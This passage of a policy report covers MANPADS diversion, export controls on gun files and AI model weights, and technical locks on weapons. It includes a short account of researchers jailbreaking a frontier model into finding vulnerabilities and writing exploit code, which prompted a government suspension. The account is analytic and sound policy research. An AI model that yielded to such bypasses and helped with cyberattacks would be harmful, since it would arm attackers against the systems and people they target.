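The largest change is the rise of Chinese designs. An earlier study found one armed group in the region with Chinese-designed MANPADS between 1996 and 2001, and another found three between 1998 and 2013. Schroeder found at least 14 groups between 2015 and mid-2023. Better phones and social media probably explain some of the increase, but not the appearance of models that hardly existed outside state arsenals before.

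### Syria: one purchase, several broken promises

In or around 2012, Syrian rebels secretly received several dozen FN-6s, an advanced Chinese model. Unnamed officials and rebels told the New York Times that Qatar had bought the missiles from Sudan and moved them through Türkiye, which Sudan denied. Schroeder considers the account consistent with the evidence because few other governments could have been the source, the rebels also had other newly made Sudanese munitions, and the production dates on the FN-6s fit.

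If the account is right, China's original sale to Sudan was the kind of government-to-government sale that the rules permit, and the failures were in the later transfers. Sudan would have needed China's consent to pass the missiles on, and nobody should have given them to rebels. China also had a duty to weigh the risk of diversion before selling, although the date of the sale is not public and it may have come before APEC adopted its guidelines in 2004.

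The missiles did not stay with the groups that first received them. A sponsor can choose the first recipient but has little control over where a missile goes next. Islamic State fighters used an FN-6 to shoot down an Iraqi military helicopter in 2014. In 2016, Lebanese authorities seized a complete FN-6, most likely from Syria, from an arms trafficker with alleged ties to an al-Qaeda affiliate.

### Sudan: eight models in one arsenal

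The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were a paramilitary arm of the Sudanese state until they went to war with the army in April 2023. Schroeder identified eight models of MANPADS, five of them advanced, in their possession between then and early 2026. No other armed group in the region has such a varied documented arsenal, and of the others only Hezbollah has been seen with more than four models.

| Model | Design | Generation | Complete weapon visible? |
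|---|---|---|---|
| HN-5 | Chinese | First | Yes |
| Strela-2 type | Soviet | First | Yes |
| Igla-1 | Soviet | Second | No |
| Igla | Soviet | Third | Yes |
| Igla-S | Russian | Third | No |
| QW series | Chinese | Third | No |
| FN-6 type | Chinese | Third or fourth | Yes |
| FN-16 | Chinese | Third or fourth | Yes |

The number of models does not indicate how many missiles armed groups hold, and for three models the available images show only parts. However, the variety of models suggests several sources.

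The FN-16, an updated FN-6 with a better seeker and a longer range, is the most revealing case. The first one documented outside government control appeared in October 2023, in an RSF video of a government plane being shot down near Nyala in Darfur. UN investigators thought the launch tube was probably from an SA-7, but Schroeder identified it from its markings as an FN-16. As of August 2023, the defence publisher Jane's knew of only three importers: Cambodia, Cameroon and Pakistan. No armed group was known to have any that the RSF could have bought or captured, so a state or its agent very probably supplied them or helped the RSF to get them. This conclusion rests on ruling out other sources, and it does not show which state was involved.

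The rest of the arsenal is harder to explain. Schroeder could definitively trace only an FN-6 and several Strela-2-type tubes to Sudanese government stocks. They were in a depot that the RSF reportedly captured in Khartoum in 2023. UN investigators found it credible that the United Arab Emirates had sent anti-aircraft missiles through Chad, which the Emirates deny. The American mission to the UN cited reports that the Russian Wagner Group had moved MANPADS into Sudan through the Central African Republic, but Wagner's leader denied supplying the RSF. Schroeder has no reason to doubt these claims of foreign supply but cannot confirm them, because none came with images, shipping papers or serial numbers.

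Sudan also shows a weakness in any rule based on who the recipient is, because a lawful recipient can become a non-state actor without any missile being transferred. The army had held FN-6s since at least the mid-2000s, and RSF units may have had access to them while they still served the state.

### Sponsors as the main source

Armed groups get advanced missiles from looted depots, other armed groups and foreign governments. Schroeder concludes that foreign governments are the main source in the Middle East and North Africa, and that Iran supplies groups in more of the region's countries than any other government does.

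The evidence against Iran is circumstantial but unusually specific. Apart from China, it is the only government known to hold both the QW-1 and the QW-18. Kata'ib Hezbollah, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Hamas have all obtained QW-series missiles or parts, and all four receive Iranian arms. In January 2013 Yemeni authorities stopped a ship called the Jihan on its way from Iran with 67 MANPADS components. Five years later Hamas's military wing paraded QW-18 gripstocks in Gaza. Two of them had the same lot number and year of manufacture as a gripstock from the Jihan, and their serial numbers differed from its serial number by nine and ten.

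Even so, only five members of the UN panel called the Jihan shipment a violation of the arms embargo on Iran, and three called it a probable violation. That doubt remained although investigators had the captured cargo, navigation data and a crew to interview, so a government that supplies missiles more carefully has little to fear from them. Exposure also does not necessarily bring a response. In November 2024, the US State Department told Schroeder that it knew of no efforts by the foreign backers of Sudan's warring sides to stop the flow of MANPADS, apart from the UN's extension of its arms embargo.

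### Why a diverted missile may not work

Once a missile has escaped control, its condition, the other parts it needs and the user's skill still limit what it can do. Age is the least reliable of these limits. Schroeder found dates on Strela-2M tubes in images from 2015 to 2020, and those tubes were 32 to 47 years old when they came to light, far beyond the published shelf life. But some old Libyan components were still serviceable when international experts tested them in 2013, as were Colin King's Peruvian missiles. Drew Prater, a former US bomb-disposal technician, X-rayed about three dozen illicit missiles in South Asia in 2006 and saw no internal decay.

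Whether an old missile still works depends more on how it was stored than on when it was made. Schroeder asked Prater how likely a Strela-2 type from the 1970s was to work today. Prater said "highly likely" for one from a climate-controlled depot with regular maintenance, "likely" for one from a buried cache and only "possible" for one from an ordinary building in the region. These are one expert's judgements, not test results. Moisture, sunlight and rough transport all damage missiles, and looted ones have probably been exposed to some of each.

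Groups in Gaza and Iraq launched Strela-2-type missiles between 2020 and 2023, so at least some still fly. We can't estimate what share still fly from these launches, because groups seldom publish videos of duds. Syrian rebels reported that all their captured Strela-2 types were useless but that three of their four Igla-1s worked.

New missiles fail too. One Syrian commander said most of the FN-6s his side received did not work, and that some had exploded and killed or wounded six of his men. One FN-6 photographed in Syria had a gripstock dating from 2007, so old age probably does not explain the failures. Faulty manufacture, bad handling or poor training could have caused them, but there is too little information to tell which.

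Armed groups improvise when they lack parts. Most of the launchers in images from Gaza and Iraq had home-made batteries, either because the factory ones had run out or because the substitutes last longer. Hamas attached its QW-18 gripstocks to Strela-2-type tubes, a combination nobody had seen before, and it is unclear whether the two are compatible. Missiles supplied for vehicle-mounted launchers are harder to adapt. Russia exported Igla-S missiles for such launchers to Libya and Syria, and its officials said that it had sent no gripstocks and that the missiles would not work with gripstocks. Rebels in Syria nevertheless posed with an Igla-S tube attached to an Igla-1 gripstock, but it is unknown whether the weapon could fire.

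A lack of training can limit an armed group's use of its missiles, but photographs rarely show this. Rebel groups in Darfur received several Iglas from the Sudan People's Liberation Army, a southern Sudanese force. UN investigators concluded that the missiles were of limited use to the rebels because they came without training. The RSF may have got round this problem, since officers who change sides can bring their skills with them, and a former air force captain appears in its posts with several types of missile.

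All these limits affect looted missiles most, because a sponsor can provide a new missile, the matching parts and an instructor together. The Jihan carried 20 missiles, 7 gripstocks and 40 batteries. Two batteries for every missile looks more like planned supply than loot from a depot. The FN-6 failures show that sponsored missiles can still fail, but withholding parts and training will do little when a supplier wants the weapon to work.

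### Do strict exporters leak little?

Schroeder takes the absence of Western missiles among armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa as a sign that Western export controls and depot security remain strong. That is plausible, since several governments in the region own American or European models. But the absence is partly due to the fact that the depots these groups looted in Iraq, Libya and Syria held mainly Soviet designs, so there were few Western missiles to take.

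Ukraine is a harder test because Western missiles went there in large numbers during a war. The United States alone had delivered more than 1,400 Stingers by mid-2022, according to The War Zone. In October 2023 a Russian diplomat claimed that 20 per cent of the arms sent to Ukraine were being diverted.

To check such claims, Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues (2025) collected official reports and photographs of 2,587 weapons seizures in Ukraine from 2023 and 2024 for *Weapons Compass*. They used hand grenades and shoulder-fired rockets as indicators, because police seize them often and the Survey knew which models had circulated before the invasion. Western models made up 11 per cent of the 4,129 grenades they could identify and 22 per cent of the 232 rockets. Police seized the Western items across the country, usually one or two at a time. Only two seizures included ten or more Western grenades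 of the same model, whereas organised theft would more likely have produced crates of identical grenades.

The seizures included only four anti-aircraft missiles, all Soviet-designed Iglas. A priest in Kherson had tried to sell two of them, along with some rocket parts, for about $2,600. The researchers found only one Western MANPADS in any seizure since the invasion, a Polish Piorun that Ukrainian authorities recovered from a flat in Donetsk region in 2022.

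Court records show a similar pattern. Schroeder and colleagues found 21 cases from 2023 and 2024 that involved portable missiles, including anti-tank missiles. Western weapons or parts appeared in five, and in four of those the item was a single anti-tank missile. Prosecutors also pursue small lapses, with some defendants charged or fined merely for failing to properly document the use of Javelin anti-tank missiles.

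Most reports of weapons being smuggled out of Ukraine have been discredited. A "Javelin" that a Mexican outlet reported as coming from Ukraine was a different weapon, of a type that had circulated in Latin America for years. An INTERPOL official said the agency had looked into reported seizures in Finland and Spain and that those reports had been debunked. The researchers mention one potentially significant attempt to traffic Western portable missiles out of Ukraine, but too little is known about the defendants' intentions to judge it.

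Seizures show only what police find, and police cannot search territory under Russian occupation. Still, if Russia's 20 per cent figure applied to portable anti-aircraft missiles, hundreds of Stingers would be missing, and it would be surprising if none had turned up in two years of seizures. The evidence is good enough to reject diversion on that scale, but not to show that no missile has been diverted.

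Ukraine's record differs sharply from that of the Afghan guerrillas, who also received Stingers during a war. One difference is that the recipient in Ukraine is a government, as the Wassenaar text requires, with an army that keeps records and courts that punish losses. Ukrainian soldiers also need the missiles every day. The comparison is premature in one respect, because the Afghan Stingers became a problem mainly after the Soviet withdrawal, and the Ukrainian seizure data end in 2024. The Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still warns that loss, abandonment and informal stockpiling in Ukraine create conditions for diversion.

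Strict exporters also cannot control what an enemy captures. Poland sold Grom missiles to Georgia in 2007, and Russian forces captured several in the 2008 war. In 2014 Ukrainian troops seized a Grom from a Russian-backed group in Donetsk, and the research organisation Conflict Armament Research traced it to the Georgian batch. In March 2022 Russian troops left three complete Verbas, Russia's newest model, near Kyiv, where the Ukrainian military recovered them.

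### What one willing supplier can undo

An armed group needs only one government willing to supply it with missiles. Iran's clients, the Syrian rebels and probably the RSF all obtained advanced models this way, when nearly every government had endorsed rules against such transfers. At least five of the seven advanced models that Schroeder lists in the region had not been publicly documented outside government control before 2011, so armed groups are not simply passing around stock from before the rules.

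Yet the nineteen refusals still matter. Drug cartels could easily afford advanced MANPADS, but documented cases of their acquiring them are rare. Most non-state holders either have a government sponsor or have overrun a government depot, and the missiles that spread further tend to stay in the same region. The rules seem to have narrowed access from anyone with enough money to groups with a sponsor or a captured arsenal. This is a gain, though the rules do least to restrict the groups that are already best armed.

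The gain depends on two features of missile supply. A sponsor picks its clients, so its missiles reach its friends and some of their neighbours rather than every group that wants them. It also has to move the weapons physically, which gives others a chance to intercept them. Naval forces have stopped more than a dozen arms shipments to the Houthis since the Jihan. A developer that publishes model weights does not choose who downloads the file, and there is no cargo for a navy to stop. One willing publisher therefore supplies every group that can run the model, including those that every other developer has refused.

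## Export controls on files: printed gun designs and AI models

Governments had to deal with a downloadable weapon before they faced the same problem with AI models. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the American group Defense Distributed, fired the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. A 3D printer builds an object from a design file, and the group put the Liberator's files on its website, DEFCAD. The technology news site AIwire (2013) reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days.

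### The Liberator files

Within days, the US State Department wrote to Defense Distributed about the Liberator and nine other printable gun components. It asked the group to take the files down while officials decided whether they were covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military goods. The department considers posting a file on the open internet an export because the file becomes available to foreigners. Defense Distributed complied. The Digital Media Law Project's *3D Printed Guns and the First Amendment* points out that the letter was worded as a request, but that refusing would surely have led to penalties.

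By then other sites had copies, including the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. After the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, the owner of the design-sharing site Thingiverse had removed designs for gun parts from it, and Defense Distributed had set up DEFCAD in response.

The arithmetic used earlier for model weights shows how little the State Department could hope to recover. If 100,000 people held the files, each would have to delete their copies with a probability of about 99.9993 per cent to give even a 50 per cent chance of eliminating every copy. Some people probably downloaded the files more than once, but even with only 10,000 holders the figure would be 99.993 per cent.

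Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the department had violated its constitutional rights to free speech and to bear arms. It asked the courts to suspend the restriction during the case, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refused. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* overstates that decision, because the judges did not settle the free-speech question. They compared the harm of making the group wait, which would be some lost time if it won, with the harm of letting it publish files that would stay online for good even if it lost.

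In 2018 the federal government reversed its position and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued and obtained a court order blocking the release, but some files had gone online a few days earlier. The digital-rights group EFF complained that the court had ordered the removal without considering free speech. It also objected that the export system gave officials total discretion over such files, which they had used against Defense Distributed but not against other publishers. Wilson then began selling the files by post to buyers inside the United States, which an export rule doesn't prevent.

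### Armed groups and printed guns

The Liberator was a poor weapon, and there is little sign that armed groups wanted it. Later designs were more useful. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine, combines printed parts with metal ones and needs no regulated gun components. Its designers released the files in 2020. Fighters resisting Myanmar's military government have made and carried it since 2021. It seems to have been mainly a stopgap for those who couldn't yet capture or buy factory-made rifles. Dissident republicans in Northern Ireland have also posed with one. In 2019 a gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people with home-made weapons, some of which had printed parts, but the guns jammed repeatedly.

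Published designs have reached non-state actors, and they have mattered most where ordinary guns were hard to get. Even with the files, a maker still needs tools, some skill and ammunition, which a printer cannot produce.

### When export law exempts published information

US export law generally does not control published information, partly to protect free speech and partly because a licence does little once anyone can read the material. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Their exclusion for published information, section 734.7, covers widely disseminated software, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* ITAR has a similar exclusion for information in the public domain.

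If publishing a file exempts it from export controls, anyone can escape the controls by publishing. In the Liberator case, the State Department said that publishers needed permission before putting controlled data into the public domain. That requirement closes the gap, but it also makes people ask an official for permission to speak, which is why the case became a constitutional dispute.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's list to Commerce's, where the exclusion would have lifted controls on the files. Commerce therefore wrote an exception that keeps control over code that a printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, frame or receiver, even when someone posts it online. States challenged the transfer, and an appeals court allowed it to take effect for these files in 2021. US regulators can therefore restrict the publication of a particular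 kind of file, but they decided not to do so for AI models.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added AI model weights to its list of export-controlled items. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) classified them as ECCN 4E091. One reason it gave was a Department of Homeland Security assessment that AI might make it easier for both states and non-state actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

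The rule required a licence to send certain weights to a broad set of countries. It applied at first to models whose training took 10²⁶ or more computational operations, and only if their weights were unpublished. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, it also left out any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If C is the number of operations used to train an unpublished model, and C(open) the number used for the most advanced published model, the weights needed a licence only when:

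C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C(open)

Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, while the best published model had taken 10²⁶. The closed model's weights would need an export licence. If another developer then published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the closed weights would no longer need one. That developer could be in any country, so a Chinese release could loosen an American control.

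The exclusion makes sense if its purpose is to avoid restricting what everyone can already get, but the number of operations is an imperfect measure of that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. A developer who trains efficiently, or distils another company's model, can match a closed model's ability with far less computing. If that developer published its model, the closed one would still need a licence despite being no more powerful.

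Several other parts of the rule resemble the missile guidelines. It set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad, much as the Wassenaar text does for missile depots. It let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries move their weights without individual permission, except to countries under an arms embargo. It also applied to some weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology.

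The rule also presumed that renting certain cloud services to some customers would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this amounted to restricting certain cloud services in China, and the government reopened the loophole when it dropped the rule.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

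Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and many lawyers have since described it as rescinded. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue a violation, so ignoring the rule carried some risk. There is therefore almost no evidence about how well ECCN 4E091 would have worked. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would have kept only secret weights from spreading, because a developer that needed a licence to send weights to a foreign data centre could have published them worldwide without one.

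### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

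Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

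The government acted on national security grounds. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (word requests to get round their safeguards) and use them for cyberattacks. Its concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials had some reason to hurry, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that it differs from Fable 5 only in its safeguards.

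Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The government's letter gave no details of the threat, and the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, mainly asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all of the industry's new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

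Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests of the same technique on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight comparison models could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in these results, though it adds that government evaluators agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the results are right, the behaviour that alarmed the government gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The tests do not show that a broader bypass would be harmless, and the government may have worried more about what someone would find next.

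On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse.

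### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was weaker than its effect suggests. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence from then on. Lawfare explains that this avoids the delay of rulemaking and public comment, and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's two legal grounds for the controls. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' cyber capabilities give some factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power against every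 foreigner in every country.

The main dispute is whether someone who uses a model remotely has received an export. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers but not its weights. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access.

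The government could reply that a model's answers give away the model, since a rival can train another model on them, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. Export rules treat giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exempt object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source from it. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because distillation can work with few examples, and copying part of a model's ability may therefore take less work than reconstructing a program.

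A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not delay the withdrawal, because Anthropic complied within hours while disputing the order. They matter more for the next case, because a company might go to court before complying.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model it described as competitive with Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. On 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable 5 came back, Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a widely used American platform for sharing models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes.

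That is large for a file but small as an obstacle to copying. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about three and a half hours:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

Anthropic's models had been available for three days when the Commerce order arrived. In that time, one such connection running at full speed could download a file of this size about 20 times. If Anthropic had published the models' weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late to contain them.

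Moonshot attached conditions to the release of Kimi K3. It had released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The K3 licence is a new document with its own commercial threshold, although *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls it another modified MIT licence. Users can still download, alter and run K3 themselves.

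Terms like these work on companies that a developer can find and sue. They are meant to get payment or attribution from large businesses, and a criminal group has no reason to follow them. Moonshot also can't use them to get the file back. At most, it could win damages or a court order against a named user, who might be in a country that wouldn't enforce the judgment.

The table compares the three withdrawals. The entry for Kimi K3 is hypothetical, because nobody has tried one.

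| Files or models | Who acted or could act | Time from decision to withdrawal | What remained available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberator files, 2013 | State Department, through Defense Distributed | Days at most | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | Hours | Answers that users had already received |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Moonshot or Hugging Face, on their own pages only | Probably hours | Every copy already downloaded |

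In all three cases, a publisher or host can act quickly on what it controls. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic controlled the only working copies of its model, so shutting down its service made the model unavailable. Anthropic could also restore the service, so a mistaken order would have done less harm.

### American policy on open weights

The United States has never required a licence to publish an ordinary language model's weights. In 2024 the NTIA report advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict open weights yet. The 2025 rule exempted open weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release weights openly.

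The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls this a middle ground, because companies can decline to take part.

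The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises compulsory licensing to publish or release AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The requirement does not formally conflict with the order, because the order limits only what officials may do under that part of it, and the Commerce letter relied on older export law. Developers could therefore still need permission despite the order.

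By the autumn, Congress was more concerned about models from China. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The investigation found that American companies were widely using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

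The committees compare this with the spread of telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. They also cite a September report that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The committees say Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release five months before.

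Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but not what the company gives away. This is the most direct American evidence that export controls do not cover open releases from abroad.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. They include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Most of this is meant to reduce dependence on China. Contractors would have a reason to comply because they could lose government business, but that threat would not deter a criminal group.

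### Controls before and after release

If tests reveal a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still withhold the weights. After release, any rule has to be applied to many people who hold copies and may not want to cooperate.

American export law might be better suited to stopping a planned release of weights than it was to stopping the use of Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, so the biggest objection to the June letter would not apply. But the free-speech objection would be much stronger, because the government would be forbidding a publication, as it did with the Liberator. Commerce would also need to explain why the exclusion for published material did not apply, or write an exception to it like the one for printable guns.

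No such rule would bind Moonshot or Zhipu. China's government could stop them, and it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its motive may be commercial or strategic rather than concern about misuse, but the limits would affect armed groups elsewhere in a similar way. Controlling models before release therefore requires at least the US and Chinese governments to take part, and the missile record suggests that the system would fail if even one capable developer stayed outside it.

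Controls after release can still reduce misuse, each for a different group of people. Platforms can take down a file or refuse to list versions altered for crime. This stops casual searchers, although DEFCAD's origins show that determined publishers will build another site. Companies that rent out computers can check their customers and cut off abusers. This could matter more for very large models, because fewer people can run them at home. The 2025 rule would have restricted some of these rentals to stop controlled models from being trained for China, but it did not cover the use of published models.

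Buyers can refuse a model, but that protects only their own systems. Users remain subject to criminal law, and the June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution comes after the damage, and it works best against people who have something to lose and are within reach of a court.

### The case for leaving models open

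The suspension of Fable 5 is also an argument for open weights, because anyone who can withdraw a dangerous model within hours can also withdraw a useful one, for good reasons or bad. Customers lost the model in one evening because of a dispute between a company and a government that didn't involve them. A hospital or bank that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working. Foreign users have more reason to worry, since the order was aimed at them.

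Restricting a model also takes it away from defenders. Gizmodo reported the complaint that the ban kept American security professionals from using the models to protect systems. If attackers can get an open model of similar strength, restricting the closed one may leave defenders worse off. This argument depends on how similar the two models are, and it is weakest for the first model to reach a new level of ability, because attackers have no substitute for it.

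Official discretion is also a concern. The State Department singled out one publisher of gun files, and Commerce sent its letter to one AI company without putting its evidence in writing. A general rule with a published threshold would be fairer and easier to challenge. But it would take longer to write, and the 2025 rule suggests that a new administration might drop it before it took effect.

Some of the benefits of openness can be delayed briefly while developers and outsiders test a model. Moonshot offered access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. Moonshot had its own reasons for the delay, but a developer could use such a period to have outsiders test for dangerous abilities, and could cancel publication if they found any. Eleven days is a short time for testing, and the developer would have to be willing to cancel after announcing a date. Even a month would delay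 open access only slightly, and it would give governments a chance to object while there was still only one copy to control.

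## Engineering studies of locks built into weapons

An export licence binds only people who obey it or whom a court can reach, but a lock built into a weapon should also prevent a thief from using it. Such locks are called technical-use controls. They stop a weapon from working without authorisation, or outside a set time or place. The most developed examples are on nuclear weapons.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

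By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. After a critical report from a congressional committee, President Kennedy halted further deliveries, and engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, hurried to build a coded lock, which became known as the permissive action link (PAL). Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, says the lock should keep out enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original worry was the allies.

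The Small Arms Survey describes a PAL in its simplest form as two tamper-proof boxes. One is buried inside the weapon. The other holds encrypted information that the weapon needs to operate, and sends it to the first box for decryption only after receiving a key, code or other signal. Neither box works without the other. This is only an outline, because real designs are secret.

The lock also depends on people and equipment. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, two different codes must be entered at about the same time, so that nobody can arm the weapon alone, and the codes are usually changed on a regular schedule. Someone has to hold the codes, someone else has to decide when to release them, and technicians need equipment to change them. An American code-management system from about 1995 required 14 purpose-built tools, nine software and five hardware. The US Department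 of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) described PALs as supplementing rather than replacing the administrative controls on nuclear weapons.

There is no known case of anyone detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The Survey attributes this partly to guards and careful stock-keeping. As far as the public knows, no thief has had an American nuclear weapon to work on, so the record is little evidence of how long the lock would hold.

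The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected at the time that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Armies want a weapon that always fires on command and never fires otherwise, but a lock that helps prevent unwanted firing can also interfere with firing on command. The same objection applies to missiles and pistols, though soldiers have to use those quickly.

### Designing a lock for a portable missile

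The Small Arms Survey's 2015 design study used the American Stinger as its model. It considered three kinds of lock, which a designer could combine: a key or code, an expiry date, and a GPS-based limit on where the missile will fire. In each case the authorisation would eventually lapse, and someone with special equipment would have to renew it.

The location limit depends on a GPS receiver, which would take too long to find its position. A receiver that has been switched off in storage has no data on where the satellites are, and the study estimates that it would need about 15 minutes to get a first position. The Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds once activated, and its operators train to activate, track and fire within 10 seconds.

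900 ÷ 45 = 20 batteries used up before the first fix

900 ÷ 10 = 90 times the trained firing time

The 15-minute figure comes from a 1996 document, and many current receivers need only about half a minute to find their position from a cold start under an open sky. Half a minute is still too slow, because it would use up two-thirds of the battery's life and is three times as long as the operator has. Jamming, which is common in war zones, could prevent the receiver from finding its position at all.

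Keeping the receiver on standby would require a second battery, which someone must keep charged, in a weapon designed to need almost no maintenance. A simpler solution is to use GPS only as a clock. According to the study, the time signal arrives in under a millisecond, so the missile could compare the date with a stored expiry date without working out its location. A field depot could check the location beforehand and authorise the weapon for the next few days.

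The study also compared four places to put the lock, including the friend-or-foe unit, a box on the operator's belt that queries an aircraft's transponder and sounds a tone if the aircraft is friendly.

| Place | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Close to the guidance system | Little spare room; affects weight and balance, and needs costly testing |
| Gripstock | On newer Stingers, it can already send software to the missile | Has no power for a clock while in storage |
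| Battery | Easy to build so that it fails after one to five years | Armed groups have made their own batteries |
| Friend-or-foe unit | Crews already reload its codes every few days | The missile fires without it, so the gripstock would need redesigning |

The Survey tentatively favours putting the Stinger's lock in the gripstock. It suggests that an expiring battery would not be enough unless the gripstock could also recognise approved batteries.

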